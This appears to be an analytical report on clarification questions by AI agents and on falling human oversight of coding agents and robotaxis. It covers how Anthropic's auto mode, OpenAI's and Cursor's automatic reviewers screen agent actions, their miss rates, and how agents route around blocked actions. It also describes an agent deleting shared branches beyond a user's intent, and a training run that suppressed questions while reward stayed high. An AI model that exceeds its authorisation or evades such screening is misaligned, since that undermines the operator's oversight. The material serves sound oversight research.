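Judging questions by their outcomes worked best for all three models. Real users may see smaller gains, because the simulated users already knew the answers they were looking for and could have given hints. Since these models always asked, the comparison measures the quality of their questions and doesn't test whether rating single replies makes models stop asking.

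Zhang and colleagues also trained models that could choose between asking and answering. The Llama 2 version's choices matched human judgements of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, barely above the 52.1% expected from random choice. The method therefore improved the models' questions much more than their ability to tell when to ask.

*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), which tests whether a model can work out which object a user means, gives more direct evidence that training can suppress questions. In one run using GRPO, a common training method that rewards a model for good results, the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 practice conversations. By the end, it answered after one question in 84% of the conversations that needed two or three. This happened in only one run. The model's average reward was still fairly high (0.88, compared with 0.94 for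 the best models), so a developer who looked only at the average might not notice the problem.

### Rewarding the right questions

Training can also make a model much better at asking. In the same test, an untrained model was slightly less accurate than one that never asked questions, and most of its questions were offers to add an item to the user's shopping cart or help with something else. A trained model asked in every ambiguous conversation and in none of the unambiguous ones. But the test covers only one narrow kind of ambiguity, and real jobs contain many.

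Several newer methods try to reward only the questions that help. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes one that compares the conversation with and without the user's answer. The reward is

log(P(right result | with the answer) / P(right result | without it))

where a separate, fixed model estimates both probabilities. If the user's answer raises the probability of the right result from 20% to 80%, the reward is about 1.4. If it changes nothing, the reward is zero. The method can't reward a question that the model never asks, so a model as silent as Qwen 3 Coder would first have to learn to ask in some other way.

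*Asking What Matters* (2026) uses measurements of which kinds of missing information affect success on software tasks to train a model to ask about those kinds. *SpeakRL* (2025) instead has a language model grade each question. This raised a model's success rate on a set of conversations about tasks such as booking hotels from 26% to 46%, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4's 44%.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* reports that a medium-sized model asked better questions and completed more tasks after training with an F1 score, which penalises both missed and needless questions. The gains carried over between software and database work, which gives operators some reason to hope that a model can learn to ask well in one field and then do so in others.

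### Who decides that a question was needless?

In these tests, people either chose what to leave out or used a program to delete details that people had written down. Every gap therefore involves something that somebody already had a concept for, so even a perfect score would not show whether a model would ask about something nobody had thought of, the equivalent of carbon-14 in a diamond.

The scoring can also penalise good questions. Pu and colleagues' simulated user answers only questions about the deleted information and otherwise tells the agent to use its best judgement. Suppose an agent asks whether it may overwrite an old backup, and the original instructions never mentioned backups. The answer won't help it pass the test, so asking lowers its measured gain per question, even though a real operator might have been very glad to be asked.

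The same problem could affect training. If developers reward a model only for questions that bring it closer to a result they already know is right, the reward gives it no incentive to ask about side effects the developers didn't think to check. Its query rate would fall and its test scores would rise, but it might have learned to stop asking some of the questions operators would most want to hear.

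## What has happened to operator involvement in deployed systems?

In benchmark tests, researchers choose the tasks and decide what to leave out of the instructions. People who use a real product choose their own tasks, change its settings, and sometimes stop reading its questions, so the product's query rate can fall even if it understands them no better. Coding agents and driverless taxis have the best public records so far. Nearly all the figures come from the companies that sell these products, which want customers to believe their systems need little supervision.

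### How often Claude Code asks

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examines how people used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from late 2025 to early 2026. The researchers couldn't read the sessions for privacy reasons, so they had Claude classify them. They counted in turns, which start when Claude begins to work and end when it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude asked for clarification and users interrupted it more often as tasks got harder, but Claude's questions rose faster.

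Anthropic seems to have made two comparisons using the phrase "more than twice as often", and they don't conflict. The main text of its study compares Claude's questions on the most complex tasks with its questions on the simplest, as The Decoder correctly reports. Anthropic's list of major findings, which Kostov copies in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, compares Claude's questions with users' interruptions on the most complex tasks.

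Cosmic's *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a software company's blog post, gives figures that Anthropic's text doesn't. By its figures, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks and users interrupted in 7.1%, a ratio of 2.3. If the 16.4% figure is right, Claude must have asked in fewer than 8.2% of turns on the simplest tasks.

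If better models lead people to hand over harder work, Claude will probably ask more questions per turn. It could still ask fewer per hour, because harder work may also involve longer turns. For example, Claude would ask about five questions per hour of work if turns lasted one minute and 8% of them included a question, but only about two if turns lasted five minutes and 16% did.

Anthropic warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. Claude's most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to get diagnostic information or test results (21%), to clarify vague or incomplete requests (13%), to ask for passwords or other access (12%), and to get approval for an action (11%). About half of the stops, those to offer a choice or clarify a request, were questions about what the user wanted. A model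 that better predicted what users want could ask fewer of these questions, but it would still have to ask for passwords and other access.

When users interrupted Claude, their most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Some of these interruptions probably happened because Claude hadn't asked a question it should have.

### Less approval, more interruption

People supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions, and this rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rise, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic attributes this to new users checking each action beforehand, while experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong.

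This is plausible, but a user who has turned off approvals has to notice a problem without a prompt, and even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run uninterrupted. The comparison also covers only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared in February must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may differ from other users in ways besides experience, and may have been more willing to trust the tool from the start.

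Customers who build their own agents on Claude also seem to supervise hard tasks less closely. Anthropic estimates that people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. It treats both figures as upper limits, because Claude sometimes classified actions as having human involvement when they had none.

The study's clearest evidence that involvement has fallen comes from Anthropic's staff. Between August and December 2025, their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Careless supervision could explain the drop in interventions but is unlikely to explain the higher success rate, so a better system is the most likely cause. Anthropic was also improving the product around the model, and its staff were getting more practice with it, so these changes may also have contributed.

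The trend is less clear for everyone else. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October and January. They grew steadily instead of jumping whenever a new model came out, so Anthropic concludes that capability wasn't the only cause. These turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when the number of users was doubling, perhaps because the new users used Claude differently. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds throughout.

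The mix of work also changed. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026. As a made-up example, suppose a person steps in five times during a typical repair session and twice during any other. The shift would then cut the average from about 3.0 interventions per session to 2.6, even if the model had not improved.

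Anthropic also estimates that the value of the average session rose by 27%, so this shift may not be toward easier work. But valuable work doesn't always need many questions. A long report with a clear outline may be worth more than a small repair to a poorly understood program, yet need fewer questions.

### What happened to permission prompts

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file write and command, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue" and reports that users accepted 93% of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97% and suggested that many people were clicking without reading.

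An approval rate of 97% is weak evidence of this, because nearly all the requests may be fine. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which is not subject to fatigue, approves about 99% of the requests it reviews. Refusals could have dropped from 7% to 3% because users became less careful or because Claude made fewer bad requests, and Anthropic may not have measured the same mix of users both times.

Anthropic also ran an experiment, which is better evidence. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company and gave them coding work. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic screening, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode allowed.

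Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop fits the laboratory evidence on habituation, but fatigue built up during the session can't explain why testers missed about 83% of the commands when they had seen few prompts. Real users might have been more careful, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose.

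Users looked more closely at plans than at permission requests. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. People may reject a plan for many reasons besides danger, but a rejection rate that high means they read at least some of the plans.

Many users had already stopped reviewing commands. By June 2026, 62% had turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for a command at some point, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Choosing "don't ask again" is sensible for a harmless command that comes up twenty times a day. But nearly half of users had written their own rules for allowing commands, and many of these rules would allow almost any command.

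### How automatic screening works

Auto mode lets through actions that only read information and edits to files inside the user's project. A separate model checks riskier actions, such as commands and uploads. It sees what the user wrote and what Claude is trying to do, but not Claude's explanations, so Claude can't talk it into a bad decision. It makes a quick yes/no judgement first, and reasons at length only if that judgement is to block the action. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives these error rates:

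| Type of error | Cases tested | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking an ordinary action | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missing a real action that went too far | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missing an invented attempt to leak data | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

If Anthropic had sent every action the quick check flagged to a person, that person would have had to answer about 850 needless questions per 10,000 ordinary actions. Adding the second check reduces this to 40 needlessly blocked actions, but it also lets more dangerous actions through.

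The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The test therefore excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed, and the screening may be worse at catching those. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much higher miss rate, 81%, in a test of deliberately ambiguous requests.

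In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the screening model correctly flagged the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to some code) hasn't necessarily agreed to let Claude overwrite the project's history. The screening model is in effect predicting how the user would answer a request for permission, and it makes mistakes when the user's instructions are ambiguous.

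Blocking an action doesn't usually lead to a question for the user either. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code, and Claude tried to delete branches from a shared server. Auto mode would block this, since the user may have meant only the copies on her own computer. Auto mode then gives Claude the reason, and Claude looks for a safer approach. Claude stops to consult the user only if it chooses to ask, or after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If it deletes the local copies and carries on, the user may never learn that her instruction had two meanings.

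Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14, 2026, except for users who had already chosen another default. In an October 22 update to the announcement, it said most Claude apps on these plans would follow. Users on the new default should now see far fewer permission prompts, whether or not Claude has improved.

Anthropic argues that the change also makes its users safer. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose which mode to use, and the comparison leaves out unflagged sessions. Anthropic had earlier written that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

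### OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI made a similar change to its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where Codex doesn't need approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under the old default. Instead, a second model reviewed them, approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found another way to continue in four of those seven cases and asked the user in the other three.

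In this example, the number of questions fell from 720 to three. Trębacz and colleagues say that Codex now stops for human approval roughly 200 times less often than with manual approval. This drop is far larger than the one from 5.4 to 3.3 among Anthropic's staff, and it didn't require Codex itself to become more capable.

In a set of invented cases, the reviewer caught 90.3% of the actions that went too far. Trębacz and colleagues also found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed every command beginning with "python", though such commands can do nearly anything. As at Anthropic, users had been removing the questions before the company did.

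Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has made automatic review the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that automatic review blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and that about 7% of chats include at least one interruption.

These companies' block rates aren't comparable because each counts different actions. Anthropic's 0.4% counts only ordinary actions that its screening wrongly blocked. OpenAI's 1% counts all refusals, but only among actions that would leave the sandbox. Cursor's 4% covers only actions that its sandbox and lists of approved commands didn't already handle. A company could halve its rate by sending twice as many harmless actions to the reviewer, without users noticing any difference.

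### Remote help for driverless cars

Driverless taxis also request help, usually from office staff who can view the car's camera feeds. In November 2023, the New York Times reported that workers at Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, intervened every 2.5 to five miles. Newsio's *Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles* (2023) reports that Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, replied that this figure counted how often the cars started a remote assistance session.

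According to Gizmodo's *Cruise robotaxis require remote human assistance every 4 to 5 miles* (2023), Vogt said the cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time in complex urban areas. A spokesperson said a session typically happened every four to five miles, and cars often started one before they were certain they needed help. A count of sessions therefore overstates how often cars were stuck.

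Cruise had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless vehicles, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*. The New York Times also reported 1.5 workers per vehicle, but that figure covered all of the company's operations staff, so it is weak evidence of how often the cars queried remote assistants.

After questions from Congress, Waymo reported in *Advice not control* (2026) that about 70 remote assistance agents are on duty at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that drives over four million miles a week. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, more than twice as many as at Cruise.

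Remote assistants at Cruise and Waymo seem to have broadly similar jobs. Cruise said its assistants gave directions but didn't steer. Waymo's staff also advise without driving, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), and only a US team that handles crashes and other incidents can move a stopped car. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) adds that the cars can reject the advice.

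But the two companies may have counted vehicles differently. Waymo's 3,000 includes parked cars, while Cruise may have counted only cars on the road. If Waymo's cars average 15 miles an hour including stops, four million miles a week means that about 1,600 are driving at any moment, or about 23 per agent, which is close to Cruise's figure.

Waymo's staffing also limits how much help its cars can receive. If each agent handled one car at a time and never took a break, 70 agents could assist 1,600 cars about 4.4% of the time. Cruise's cars received help 2–4% of the time. Waymo's staffing figures would fit a fleet that requests help about as often as Cruise's did, but they would also fit one that needs far less help, with agents who spend most of their shifts waiting.

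Cruise's query rate was partly a business decision. Vogt said 2–4% was low enough that there wasn't "a huge cost benefit" to reducing it much further, especially since human review was useful in some situations. Once a company is paying people to wait for requests, it costs little to have the cars send requests early. A cheaper or more cautious service could therefore have a higher query rate than a rival with worse cars.

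Operators giving up on reviewing probably explains less here than it does with coding agents, because if a remote worker ignores a request, the car may block a street and other drivers will complain. Hasty advice would be harder to detect than an ignored request.

Political pressure may produce better public data. In February 2026, Senator Ed Markey sent seven companies 14 questions, including how often people intervene, according to Senator Markey's office (2026). His March report describes large differences between the companies' safety practices. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) quotes his complaint of "a stunning lack of transparency".

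### Telling the causes apart

A falling query rate can come from a better system, a different mix of work, new default settings, or operators who have stopped reviewing. Testing each explanation would require different data.

| Possible cause | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| Better system | Questions asked, and important questions missed, when old and new versions do the same jobs with the same settings |
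| Easier work | Query rates for each type and difficulty of job, month by month |
| New defaults | Rates before and after each change of settings, compared with similar customers whose settings didn't change |
| Operators who stopped reviewing | How often they refuse planted test requests |

Anthropic could test the effect of defaults with records it probably already has. Auto mode became the default for Team customers on August 14, while Enterprise customers still had to turn it on themselves. Anthropic could compare the two groups, leaving out Enterprise customers who had already turned it on. Suppose Claude asked both groups for clarification in 12% of turns before that date, and afterwards in 9% for Team and 11% for Enterprise. A new model or a seasonal change in work would probably have affected both groups, so the default would account for about two points of the three-point drop among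 Team customers.

Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is close to what is needed to measure careless reviewing, but it should involve people working on their own projects. Having experts review a sample of real requests that users approved would also help. A 97% approval rate is not a concern if the experts would have refused almost none of them. But if the experts would have refused one in 20, users are missing more bad requests than they catch, since users refuse only 3% of all requests.

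For driverless cars, the most useful figure would be requests per mile on the same kinds of road over several years. An overall average can mislead because it also depends on where the cars drive. Suppose a company's cars request help every five miles in a city, and it then expands until half of its miles are on motorways, where they request help every 50 miles. The average improves to one request every nine miles, although the cars need as much help in the city as before. Companies would also have to report how many requests turned out to need no help. Otherwise, a company that set its cars to wait a few seconds longer before requesting help would appear to have built better cars.
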